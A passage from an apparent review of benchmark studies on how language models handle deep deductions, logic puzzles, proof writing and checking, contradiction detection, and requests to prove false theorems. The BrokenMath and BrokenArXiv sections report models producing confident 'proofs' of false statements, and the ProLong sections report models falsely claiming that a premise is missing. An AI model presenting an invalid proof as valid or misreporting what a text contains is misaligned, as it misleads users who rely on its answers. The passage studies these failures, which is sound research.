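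Short puzzles of this kind soon became easy for language models. McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls*, tested models on PrOntoQA problems of one to three steps that included irrelevant statements and premises that are false in the real world. In August 2024, GPT-4o answered 93% correctly without special instructions. Llama 3.1 405B answered 98% correctly when told to reason forwards from the facts.

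### ProLong: deductions up to 22 levels deep

*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) uses a test called ProLong to study much deeper deductions. In the programming language Prolog, a program consists of facts and rules, and the user asks whether a statement follows from them. In one of the paper's illustrations, Alice may use a company's computer system if she is approved for it and has completed security training. She is approved if the system is authorized and she is verified. She is verified if she has passed a background check, and she has passed it if someone has confirmed her identity. The question of whether Alice may use the system has depth 4, because the longest path from the facts to the answer goes through four rules. The actual test uses meaningless names, so that models cannot draw on what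 they know about offices.

Only one rule leads to each conclusion in a ProLong program, so there is a single proof and no dead ends. Every program comes with two questions, one provable and one not, so guessing would get half of them right. To make the unprovable question, the generator copies the facts for a different set of objects and alters one of the copied facts, which breaks the proof at that point. There are 100 programs at each even depth from 0 to 22, for a total of 1,200 programs and 2,400 questions.

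Depth measures only the longest path through the proof. Most rules have more than one condition, so the proof branches and grows much faster than its depth. The median program has 9 rules at depth 4, 95 at depth 10 and about 2,400 at depth 22. The text grows from 133 tokens to about 62,000. The rules are Horn clauses, which ordinary programs handle easily. A standard Prolog interpreter answers even the largest questions in about half a second.

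Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested eight reasoning models released between February and April 2026. All of them were almost perfect on shallow questions, but most were near chance beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5 did best, remaining accurate up to depth 16, but it answered only 67% of questions correctly at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with GPT-5.5 until depth 12, got much worse between depths 14 and 16, and was close to chance at depth 22.

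### Answering "unprovable"

Most of the errors were provable statements judged unprovable. As the depth increased, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 answered more often that the statement was unprovable, and GPT-5.5 did the same to a lesser extent. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly rejected 91 of the 100 unprovable statements, but it also rejected 97 of the 100 provable ones. It therefore got at most 94 of the 200 questions right, slightly fewer than the 100 expected from random guessing.

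Al-Negheimish and colleagues also examined the reasons the models gave. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly answered "unprovable" 84 times. In 34 of these cases, it named the missing fact. In 21 it wrongly cited something that was provable, in 15 it gave a vague and incomplete argument, and in 14 it gave only the answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro named the missing fact in 11% of its correct rejections.

This audit is limited because Al-Negheimish and colleagues could see only a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning and used GPT-5.5 itself to extract the reasons, checking 10% by hand. But the 34 correct reasons are very unlikely to be luck, since these programs contain thousands of facts. Apparently, GPT-5.5 traced some proofs to the break but in many other cases gave the right answer without doing so.

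When GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected a provable statement, it typically started the proof correctly and then reported that a necessary fact was missing, although the program contained it. The models had to answer 1 or 0, with no option to say "don't know", so the scores alone don't show whether a model gave up or falsely believed that the proof failed. The false reports of missing facts suggest that the models were not merely giving up.

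### Separating depth from the length of the text

In the main test, deeper questions also come with longer texts, so it is unclear which causes the errors. Al-Negheimish and colleagues therefore generated 50 programs of depth 10 and asked questions about each at six different depths. The text was the same length for every depth, with a median of 2,604 tokens. They tested four open-weight models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro and three versions of Qwen.

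Longer text and deeper inference both lowered accuracy. With the text length fixed, average accuracy fell from 85.5% at depth 0 to 68.25% at depth 10. A question at depth 0 requires only finding a fact in the program, with no inference. The same four models got 99.1% of these questions right when the program was tiny. Judging by these figures, the longer text lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, and the ten levels of inference lowered it by another 17.

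The comparison also directly tests Bjerring and Skipper's theory, which implies that an agent who can infer a conclusion can still infer it after more premises are added. At depth 4, accuracy was 97.75% when the program contained only what the two questions needed, and 77.25% when it contained much more. If these scores reflect what the models can infer, the theory is wrong about these models, whatever their step limit and rules.

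### A constant loss per level

A reasoner with a fixed limit of n steps should answer correctly up to that limit and guess beyond it. Alternatively, a reasoner may have a fixed chance of losing track of the deduction at each level. It would still get half the questions right after that by guessing, or by always answering "unprovable", since half the statements are unprovable. Its margin above 50% accuracy should therefore shrink steadily as the deduction gets longer.

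With the text length fixed, this margin was 35.5 points at depth 0 and 18.25 points at depth 10. The ratio is 0.514, and its tenth root is 0.936, so the margin shrinks by about 6% a level. The formula for accuracy at depth d is then

50% + 35.5% × 0.936ᵈ.

At depth 4, this gives 77%, which is what Al-Negheimish and colleagues observed. The table compares the formula's predictions with the other results and with those of the original test, for which the formula uses a loss of 8.7% per level. The predictions at depths 0 and 10 match the results because the loss rates were chosen to fit them.

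| Depth | Fixed text length, observed | 6.4% loss per level | Original test, observed | 8.7% loss per level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.5% | 85.5% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| 2 | 83.3% | 81.1% | 99.1% | 90.9% |
| 4 | 77.3% | 77.2% | 97.8% | 84.1% |
| 6 | 76.5% | 73.8% | 89.5% | 78.4% |
| 8 | 74.7% | 70.8% | 84.3% | 73.7% |
| 10 | 68.3% | 68.3% | 69.8% | 69.8% |

For the fixed text length, the formula is off by at most 4 points. Each figure comes from 400 answers, so errors this small could be due to chance. The fit is only rough evidence for a constant loss, because an average over four models with different step limits could also decline gradually.

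In the original test, the models lost less than 1% of their margin per level up to depth 4 but 24% per level between depths 8 and 10, so the loss per level is clearly not constant. This is probably because each extra level adds far more rules at the bottom of a deep program than at the bottom of a shallow one. If the margin shrank by about 1% for every rule, accuracy would be 95% at depth 4, 89% at depth 6 and 80% at depth 8. These figures are much closer to the results than those from a constant loss per level, though the figure for depth 8 is still 4 points too low.

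### Counting the steps that every proof needs

Counting steps instead of levels also helps explain why some models do well on problems that look equally deep. *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) points out that a puzzle generator usually records the length of one proof, although a shorter one may exist. For example, someone who can combine "if p then q" and "if q then r" into "if p then r" doesn't have to derive q to reach r. The paper therefore counts only the steps that occur in every proof under a stated set of rules. ProofWriter's depth-5 questions need 4.7 such steps on average, while the depth-5 problems in FLD×2, another collection of generated puzzles, need only about 2.

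They then generated 600 problems in which every step of the intended proof is necessary and asked models whether a statement follows from the premises, contradicts them, or does neither. The table excludes problems where the right answer was "neither".

| Model | 1–3 steps | 4–7 steps | 8–12 steps | 13 or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
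| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 90% | 45% | 22% | 13% |

The longest of these proofs have 20 steps. ProLong programs have about 9 rules at depth 4 and 23 at depth 6, and the four models in the control experiment were still 90–98% accurate at those depths. The near-perfect scores of two of these models are therefore consistent with the collapse in accuracy on ProLong beyond depth 10, where a proof takes about a hundred steps or more.

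The third model, gpt-oss-120b, did far worse, and its errors resemble those on ProLong. It answered "neither" and reported a missing premise, but the premise was in the text in every case that Juran and colleagues traced by hand. Text length was not the only cause, since accuracy among problems with fewer than 15 premises was 58% for proofs of up to 7 steps and 17% for proofs of 13 or more.

### Puzzles that require search

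In ProLong, the next step is always clear, so it barely tests the search for a proof. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) used logic grid puzzles to vary the amount of search. In one small example, Eric, Peter and Arnold live in three houses in a row, and each has a different drink and hobby. Eric drinks milk and does not live in the second house. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker, so Eric is not in the first house either and must live in the third. Arnold does not live in the first house, so he lives in the second and is the cook. The remaining clues determine the other hobbies and drinks.

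With N houses and M kinds of attribute, there are (N!)ᴹ ways to fill the grid before considering the clues. This is 216 for the example above and about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ for six houses with six attributes each. The general problem is NP-complete. Lin and colleagues generated 1,000 puzzles and counted a puzzle as solved only if every cell was right.

| Model | Under 10³ possibilities | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Over 10¹⁰ |
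|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (reasoning model) | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Increasing a model's size helped on small puzzles but hardly at all on large ones, where long chains of thought helped much more. GPT-4o solved 31.7% of the puzzles in one attempt. Making 128 attempts at each puzzle and choosing the most common answers raised the score to 37.6%. Someone who knew the solutions could have raised it to 69.1% by picking a correct attempt whenever there was one.

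The number of possible grids is an imperfect measure of how much search a puzzle requires, because good clues can eliminate most grids at once. Lin and colleagues therefore also counted how often a standard solver reached a dead end and had to backtrack. The model o1-preview used about 400 hidden reasoning tokens per dead end on puzzles with fewer than 20 dead ends, but the number of tokens stopped growing on puzzles with more than 30.

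### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported a more severe failure on the Tower of Hanoi, one of its four puzzles. The solver must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did well with few disks, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero at around eight disks, which take at least 255 moves. Near that point, they also began to write shorter chains of thought, although most were well below the 64,000-token limit. Giving them a correct algorithm in the prompt barely helped.

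Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test mistook limits on output length for failures of reasoning. At about 10 tokens per move, the answer for 13 disks does not fit into 64,000 tokens, and in one replication a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. He also noticed that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that models were marked wrong for not solving them.

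The objection about river crossing was right, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those puzzles in a revised version, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the token limit cannot explain the collapse at eight disks, because 255 moves take only about 2,500 tokens. Lawsen conceded this and suggested that the models ended their answers before reaching the limit. However, Shojaee et al. found that with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came after 40 to 50 moves, and stopping early would not by itself produce an illegal move. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used puzzles with at most eight disks and a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no answer was cut off.

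The word "collapse" may overstate how sudden the limit is, because small error rates compound over many moves. A model that gets 2% of its moves wrong would complete the 255 moves of an eight-disk puzzle without error less than 1% of the time. But it would also fail nearly half of the five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on those. Its error rate per move must therefore have increased with the number of disks.

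Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves, usually going wrong around the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that such puzzles are rare in the training data. Unfamiliarity can have a large effect. Models older than o1 solved up to 62.6% of the puzzles in a block-stacking test called Blocksworld, but less than 5% when all the words were changed. Juran and colleagues later confirmed that the two versions have exactly the same structure.

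The objection about long answers largely does not apply to ZebraLogic or ProLong, because a ZebraLogic solution has at most 36 cells and a ProLong answer is a single digit. It also does not apply to the river-crossing puzzle with an 11-move solution.

### Token limits, solvers and newer models

A model may need to write a lot before it can give a short answer. A provable ProLong statement at depth 22 depends on about 2,400 rules and 3,000 facts. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two other models wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens on average at every depth, which is at most about 8 tokens per rule at depth 22. They are very unlikely to have written out the whole proof, and a transformer can do only a limited part of the work in one pass without writing. The test therefore does not show whether these models would fail if they worked through every step.

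The limit on output was 64,000 tokens for most models and 82,000 for the Qwen models. The two Qwen3.5 models often reached the limit before answering, even at depth 10. Unfinished answers count as wrong, so some of these models' errors are not errors of inference. The limit may also explain part of the low score at depth 0 in the control experiment, where two of the four models were Qwen3.5 models. Al-Negheimish and colleagues acknowledge that a larger limit might improve the results.

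All of these scores come from models that could not use a solver. A model with a solver would not need to translate the ProLong questions, because they are already in Prolog. Shojaee and colleagues defend the ban on tools by comparing it to a maths exam in which students must integrate by hand. The ban makes sense for measuring what a model can deduce by itself, but not for predicting how a system with a Prolog interpreter would perform.

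The results also go out of date quickly. The ZebraLogic and Tower of Hanoi scores come from models that were current in early 2025, and the newest models in ProLong date from April 2026. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate at depths where most of the other models did no better than guessing, so a stronger model may well fail only at greater depths.

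## Experiments that compare finding a proof with spotting an error

In the ProLong experiments, models often failed to find a proof and reported that a fact was missing when it was in the text. The same models might still be good at spotting a bad step in a finished proof, since checking a proof takes far less computation than finding one. To test this, researchers have to give the same models both tasks.

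In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) compared finding a proof with spotting an error by testing 24 models on ProofGrid, a collection of 15 tasks. The problems consist of letters and logical symbols, so knowledge of the world does not help. A program checks whether each proof is valid.

### One proof and four tasks

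Most of ProofGrid uses *natural deduction*, a style of proof in which one may suppose something temporarily and see what follows. Suppose the premises are "if A then B", "if not A then C" and "if C then D", and the goal is "B or D". One proof is:

1. Either A or not A.
2. Suppose A. Modus ponens gives B, and therefore "B or D".
3. Suppose not A. Modus ponens gives C, then D, and therefore "B or D".
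4. Both cases lead to "B or D", so it follows from the premises.

In *proof writing*, the model receives only the premises and the goal, and has to produce all four lines. In *proof checking*, it receives a complete proof and must determine whether the proof is correct and, if not, where the first error is. For example, line 2 might use modus ponens to get C from A, although no premise is "if A, then C".

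*Proof masking* hides small pieces of a correct proof, and the model has to restore them. If line 3 began "Suppose [blank]. Modus ponens gives C", the blank would have to be "not A", because only the second premise yields C. The masked proofs in the main set have between 30% and 90% of their maskable pieces hidden. *Gap-filling* removes whole steps, such as the one from C to D, and the model has to write them. Both tasks fall between writing a proof and checking one, since the model receives part of the plan but still has to produce something that fits it.

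### Writing and checking short proofs

The easiest proof-writing task has 400 problems, most with at most three different letters and so at most eight combinations of truth values. For half of the problems, the shortest correct proof that any model found had 19 lines or fewer. The corresponding proof-checking task has 300 proofs, half of them correct, with a median length of 29 lines. Arkoudas and Batzoglou planted some of the errors, and language models made others.

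Strict marking of the written proofs rejects any departure from the rules of the notation. Tolerant marking overlooks a missing bracket, or a step that takes the left half of "p and q" when it needed the right half, as long as the reasoning is sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60% under strict marking and 94% under tolerant marking, because it often had the right argument but wrote it down incorrectly.

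| Model | Writing, tolerant | Writing, strict | Checking, yes or no | Checking, with the error located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 93% | 94% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 92% | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 84% | 95% | 92% |
| o3 | 80% | 53% | 92% | 82% |
| o4-mini | 57% | 30% | 87% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16% | 4% | 69% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33% | 21% | 46% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 10% | 51% | 23% |

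The best models are about equally good at writing proofs and checking them. The top scores are 99% for writing and 94% for checking, but the writing score comes from tolerant marking, which doesn't penalize slips such as taking the wrong half of "p and q". A model that overlooks the same slip in the checking task loses the point. Strict marking penalizes these slips, but also punctuation errors, which the checking task tells models to ignore. A fair writing score would therefore lie between the tolerant and strict scores.

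The models in the middle of the table fit the expected pattern better. o4-mini scored 87% on the yes-or-no questions, which is what a model would score if it knew 74% of the answers and guessed the rest, but it wrote valid proofs for only 57% of the problems. By the same calculation, Llama 3.1 405B would have known 38% of the answers, and it wrote valid proofs for 16% of the problems.

The pattern reverses among the lowest-scoring models. GPT-4o judged proofs no better than chance but wrote a valid one 15% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of the 300 proofs, although it could write valid proofs for a third of the writing problems. Because it rejected nearly every proof, its high accuracy on faulty proofs is not evidence that it can spot errors.

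The two tasks also use different problems, so the table cannot show whether a model fails to write a particular proof that it could have checked.

### How length affects each task

On proofs of up to about 50 lines, the ten best models checked longer proofs almost as well as shorter ones. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found the same for the strongest models in a harder division of ProofGrid with considerably longer proofs. Performance at writing proofs dropped much more in that division, from 80% on the easy problems to 22% for o3 and from 57% to 6% for o4-mini.

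Accuracy at writing proofs is harder to plot against proof length, because a failed attempt yields no correct proof to measure and each model solves a different set of problems. When Arkoudas and Batzoglou compared proofs only for problems that all the top models had solved, the lengths were similar, so they were little help in judging which model reasoned better.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou then gave four strong models 50 proofs of 720 to 987 lines, each with about 215 temporary suppositions, often nested. They planted one error in each of nine proofs and left the other 41 correct. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 69% of the proofs correctly, GPT-5.2 66%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52% and GPT-5.4 48%. All four scored below the 82% that a model would get by accepting every proof.

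These scores imply many false alarms. GPT-5.4 got about 26 verdicts wrong, and at most nine of those can be missed errors, so it must have rejected at least 17 correct proofs. These rejections resemble the false reports of missing facts on ProLong.

A checker has to judge every line correctly, so even very rare mistakes are enough to produce this result. If a model wrongly objected to one correct line in 1,600, it would reject about 2% of correct proofs with 29 lines and about 41% of those with 839 lines, the average length here. The second figure matches the observed 17 out of 41. The long proofs therefore need not involve any new kind of difficulty, although their many nested suppositions probably also make each line harder to judge. The test included only nine faulty proofs, too few for a reliable estimate of how often models overlook a real error in a long proof.

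Some tests of error-spotting have the opposite weakness. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes one in which models search mathematics papers for 717 known defects, most of them identified from corrections in later versions of the papers. The test has no penalty for false alarms, so it favours models that report many issues, and one cannot tell how much of a high score comes from better judgement. GPT-6 Astra lists about 15 issues per paper, and the other models list 2 to 7.

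### Steps that a model writes but rejects

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also compared each model's answers across tasks. Models often wrote proofs with an invalid step and then rejected the same step when it appeared on its own. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this *epistemic instability*, and they use an *epistemic stability index* to measure how well a model's answers agree across tasks.

A stability index can be the share of a model's proofs that contain no step the model rejects when given that step alone. If 60 of 300 proofs contain such a step, the other 240 are stable and the index is 240/300 = 0.8. Arkoudas and Batzoglou report high instability even in the strongest models, including on tasks where those models score well.

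An index that counts whole proofs depends on their length. For 19-line proofs, a score of 0.8 would mean that the model rejects about 1.2% of its own lines. At the same rate, 60-line proofs would score only about 0.5. A model can also be perfectly stable and still be wrong, if it always accepts the same invalid rule.

This result still matters for comparing proof-finding with error-spotting, because both involve the same step. When a model rejects a step that it wrote itself, it evidently has some ability to recognize the error that it did not use while writing, so not knowing the rule cannot fully explain the error.

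Models also sometimes write a correct proof and then reject it when asked to check it. When checking, they can judge the same kind of step differently in different proofs. In three proofs, GPT-5 objected to a step from "not both (not A) and C" to "A or not C", or a similar step, because it left the removal of a double negation implicit. In a fourth proof, it accepted a step of exactly the same form. No fixed set of rules R, in Bjerring and Skipper's sense, describes a reasoner who does this. Fragmentation might, if the different proofs call up different beliefs about the rule. Part of the variation may also be chance, since a language model can give different answers to an identical question.

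Some explanations contradict the rejections they are meant to justify. In one case, GPT-4.1 reported an error in a correct proof, went back and forth for several hundred words in the field meant for describing the error, and concluded that there was none, but left its official verdict unchanged.

### Contradictions among two to five statements

*LogiConBench*, an anonymous submission to the 2026 ICLR conference, tests for contradictions without any proofs. A program starts with a statement p and adds its negation, along with "p and q", which implies p, and "p or q", which p implies. It expands each new statement in the same way, building a network that records which statements imply or exclude each other. The program then picks two to five statements that are close together in the network and works out which combinations of "true" and "false" the links between them allow. Finally, it rewrites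 the statements in equivalent forms and translates them into English with randomly chosen words.

In the main task, the model sees a set of statements, each labelled "true" or "false", and must say whether the labels contradict each other. If "p" and "not p" are both labelled true, the contradiction is explicit, at least before the rewriting. If "p and q" is labelled true and "p or r" false, the contradiction is hidden, because finding it requires noticing that the first statement implies p and that p implies the second. The test does not sort its contradictions into these two kinds. The number of statements is only a rough guide, since two statements can conflict in a way that is hard to see, and a set of five may contain two that conflict plainly.

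The next table gives the share of correct verdicts when the models saw no worked examples.

| Model | 2 statements, consistent | 2 statements, contradictory | 5 statements, consistent | 5 statements, contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 95.3% | 93.4% | 74.9% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5 | 88.4% | 91.7% | 78.4% | 96.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.5% | 94.7% | 63.7% | 95.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 86.1% | 34.1% | 93.8% |
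| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.2% | 43.9% | 65.3% | 36.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40.5% | 44.6% | 95.1% | 2.4% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku caught 45% of contradictions in sets of two statements and almost none in sets of five, as one would expect of a reasoner that notices only obvious contradictions. The top four models caught slightly more contradictions as the sets grew. They lost accuracy only on consistent sets, which they increasingly called contradictory.

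These could be false alarms like those on the long proofs. But going by *LogiConBench*'s description of the labelling, some of the "consistent" sets may contain real contradictions, because the program checks only the links between neighbouring statements on a path. For example, a set might label "p and q" true and "not p, or q" false, with a path that runs from "p and q" to p, then to "not p", then to "not p, or q". Every link allows these labels: if "p and q" is true, then p is true and "not p" is false, but a false "not p" doesn't settle whether "not p, or q" is true. Yet if "p and q" is true, q is also true, so "not p, or q" must be true. A careful model would report the contradiction and be marked wrong.

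How often this happens depends on how often the same letter appears on different branches of the network, and the generator draws from only eight letters. Such conflicts are more likely in larger sets, which would produce the same decline on consistent sets that the table shows. The high scores on contradictory sets are more reliable evidence, because any contradiction found through the links is real.

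A second task requires the model to list every consistent combination of labels. GPT-5 got the complete list right for 38% of sets of two statements, 44% of sets of three, 25% of sets of four and 7% of sets of five. To get a list right, the model must be right about every combination, and a set of five statements has 32. If GPT-5 judged each combination separately, with the accuracy it had in the main task, it would get 66% of the lists right for two statements, 43% for three, 19% for four and 1% for five. It did worse than this for two statements, but at least as well for three or more. Errors in the answer key would lower the scores on this task too.

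Satisfiability problems, in which the task is to decide whether a list of clauses is consistent, would give experimenters finer control over how hard a contradiction is to find. If each clause joins three randomly chosen statements or their negations, nearly all long lists with far fewer than about 4.3 clauses per basic statement are consistent, and nearly all with far more are contradictory. Standard solvers need the most search near that ratio. By changing the ratio, an experimenter can vary the amount of search while keeping the number of basic statements fixed, which is not possible with LogiConBench's count of statements.

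### Requests to prove false theorems

The tasks in ProofGrid and LogiConBench make it clear that there may be an error to find. In ordinary use, people ask a model to prove something because they think it is true. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tests how models respond when the statement is false.

The final set of 504 false theorems came from more than 600 problems in mathematics competitions held in 2025. GPT-5-mini used each problem's solution to turn the problem into a plausible false theorem. A medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad then improved the wording and discarded theorems that were meaningless or too easy to recognise as false. In one original problem, six given points are the corners of a hexagon, and the contestant must find the difference between its largest and smallest possible areas. In the altered version, the task is to prove that the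 difference is 40, which is false.

When asked to prove false theorems, GPT-5 produced a "proof" for 29.0% of them, the lowest rate of the ten models. The rate was 37.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 46.6% for o4-mini and 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The other answers pointed out that the theorem was false or proved the true version instead, sometimes without mentioning the change. A language model classified the answers, and its labels matched human labels for 95% of a sample of 250.

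*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports on a successor called BrokenArXiv, which uses 87 false statements adapted from the abstracts of recent research papers. A model passes if it says the statement is false or admits that it cannot prove the statement. The table compares the failures with scores for proofs at the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

| Model | Olympiad proofs | False research statements it claimed to prove |
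|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.7% | 85.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 51.2% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 95.5% |

GPT-5.4 could write almost perfect olympiad proofs, but it also claimed to have proved most of the false statements it was given. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that models reject errors more reliably than they find proofs.

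The errors differ in kind from those in ProofGrid, though. Nothing in the hexagon theorem looks wrong until one works out the areas, so its contradiction with the facts of geometry is hidden. A model that misses the contradiction is only non-omniscient, but a model that claims a proof has drawn a conclusion that does not follow. Any supposed proof of a false theorem must contain at least one invalid step, which the model could have noticed while writing.

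If a test contains only false statements or only faulty proofs, a model can get full marks by refusing every request. *Euston* (2026) therefore pairs 200 false statements with 200 true ones, so refusing every request scores 50%. BrokenMath partly addresses this weakness by separately measuring how many of the original problems each model solves. GPT-5 solved the most, 58.2%, and across the ten models, those that solved more tended to comply less.

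### Why models comply

Checking a proof may be easier than finding one because checking is local, so a reader can judge a step from a few earlier lines without knowing the plan of the proof. Two results support this: length has only a mild effect on checking, and models reject their own bad steps when shown those steps alone. Locality also helps to explain why models comply with requests to prove false theorems. A model given a theorem without a proof has no steps to check and must work out whether the theorem is true. If this is right, models should comply more often with false versions of problems they cannot solve.

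Petrov and colleagues found that models tended to accept a false version of a problem more often when they had failed to solve the original. On problems that called for a proof, GPT-5 accepted 21.5% of the false versions when it had solved the original and 47.7% when it had not. For Qwen3-235B, the rates were 55.6% and 83.5%. But for gpt-oss-120b they were almost the same, at 42.4% and 43.2%. Since GPT-5 accepted some false theorems even when it could prove the true versions, lack of ability cannot be the only cause.

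The wording of the request is another likely cause, since "prove that" implies that the statement is true. When Petrov and colleagues told models to check the statement before attempting a proof, DeepSeek-V3.1's failure rate fell by 34 points to about 36%. The model had the same mathematical knowledge both times, so roughly half of its original failures depended on the wording. Most of the improvement came from answers that fixed the theorem and proved the corrected version without saying that the original was false. When the experimenters inserted the false theorem into the conversation as the model's own earlier answer, models complied even more often, by up to 15.6 points. In that case the model may still be treating the theorem as settled, though it is hardly deferring to the user.

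The wording cannot explain all the errors, since DeepSeek-V3.1 still "proved" more than a third of the false theorems after the warning. In one experiment, two Qwen models wrote four answers to each problem and then chose the best. They often chose a false proof even when another answer had noticed the error, and the rate at which they went along with false theorems fell by only 5 to 9 percentage points. Repeated self-checking worked better for the smaller model, lowering its rate from 55.6% to 43.1%.

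Larger models can grade proofs well when asked to. *Beyond Benchmarks* compares model graders' scores with the olympiad's final grades, which human experts had reviewed. GPT-5.4 gave Claude Opus 4.6's solutions 47.0%, the same as the final score, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave its own solutions 58.9%. The reviewers started from grades proposed by a panel of models, which may have brought the final grades closer to the model graders' scores. Still, it seems that GPT-5.4 can recognize a bad proof in one setting and yet produce one in another.

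That suggests a third explanation, that training rewards giving an answer. Developers train models on problems that have solutions, and writing "I cannot prove this" usually earns no reward. Petrov and colleagues tried to reverse the habit in the small model Qwen3-4B by training it on about 13,000 examples, most of which showed it rejecting a false theorem. Its compliance with false theorems fell only from 55.6% to 51.0%. The explanation could still be right, because a short extra round of training may be too weak to undo a habit that a much longer one created.

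The difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is more telling. GPT-5.4 claimed to prove 62% of false research statements and GPT-5.5 only 28%, while the score on research questions with definite answers rose only from 67% to 74%. The small gain in mathematical ability probably doesn't explain the large drop in false proofs. If GPT-5.5 admits failure more readily, that would explain the drop, and training is the most plausible cause, though OpenAI may have changed many things between the two models.

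An experimenter could separate the three explanations by presenting each false theorem in three ways: asking the model to prove it, asking neutrally whether it is true, and giving the model a finished false proof to check. If the model failed only when asked for a proof, that would point to the wording or to a trained habit of answering. If it also failed on the neutral question but found the bad step in the finished proof, its difficulty would be in recognizing that the theorem is false without a written proof to check.

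## Experiments on short inferences that models get wrong

In the ProLong tests, models made more errors as deductions got deeper. But depth doesn't explain every error. Models that can follow ten levels of rules still fail some problems that take two steps, and a change of wording can lower accuracy more than two extra steps do.

### Problems of at most three steps

In *There's No Such Thing as Simple Reasoning for LLMs*, Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues tested models on problems like this one: Alice is not judgmental or she is sincere; she is judgmental or she is timid; and she is not timid. It follows in two steps that she is sincere. The longest problems took three steps, and the shortest took none because the conclusion was one of the premises.

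GPT-4o, answering immediately, solved 93.2% of the zero-step problems and 76.8% of the three-step ones. Ariyani and colleagues then *fine-tuned* eight small models (trained the finished models further) on 100,000 such problems. Afterwards, seven of the eight solved at least 96% of new three-step problems.

The next tests changed the problems without changing which conclusions follow from the premises. New names and adjectives made almost no difference for Llama-3.1-8B, one of the best models. But on a set of problems with only facts and simple rules, its score fell from 99.0% to 93.2% when the list of premises contained ten repeats, and to 89.5% when the facts came first. Replacing "or" with "if" lowered scores the most. For example, "Alice is noisy or Alice is cheerful" became "If Alice is not noisy then Alice is cheerful". The table shows the results for problems like those in training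 and for a second set of facts and simple rules.

| Steps | Like training, "or" | Like training, "if" | Facts and rules, "or" | Facts and rules, "if" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 99.2% | 93.6% | 99.6% | 84.0% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 86.0% | 98.8% | 66.4% |
| 3 | 97.6% | 76.0% | 98.0% | 60.8% |

One-step inferences in the new wording were harder than three-step inferences in the old wording. Accuracy with "if" fell with each added step, so depth still mattered, but depth alone cannot predict the errors.

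Bjerring and Skipper's theory could partly describe the effect of "if" by leaving modus ponens out of the model's rules, but it cannot describe the effect of moving the facts to the front, because it treats the premises as a set, which has no order.

These results come from small models trained to answer immediately, on sentences with only one wording. The reasoning model o3-mini scored at least 98% at every depth without fine-tuning, though Ariyani and colleagues report the "if" test only for Llama-3.1-8B. Some of o3-mini's few errors came from the meanings of the words. It treated "podgy" and "overweight" as the same property and "lively" and "listless" as opposites, which is the better reading in ordinary English, but the problems treated all adjectives as unrelated.

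### Famous puzzles made easier

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, tested models on tasks that are tedious rather than difficult, such as counting words, planning trips and evaluating logical formulas. Models scored lower on longer tasks, as the ProLong results would suggest. In one task, o1 had to pick which of four sets of truth values makes a formula true. It was right every time when the formula was nested four levels deep, 73% of the time at eight levels and 35% at twelve. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

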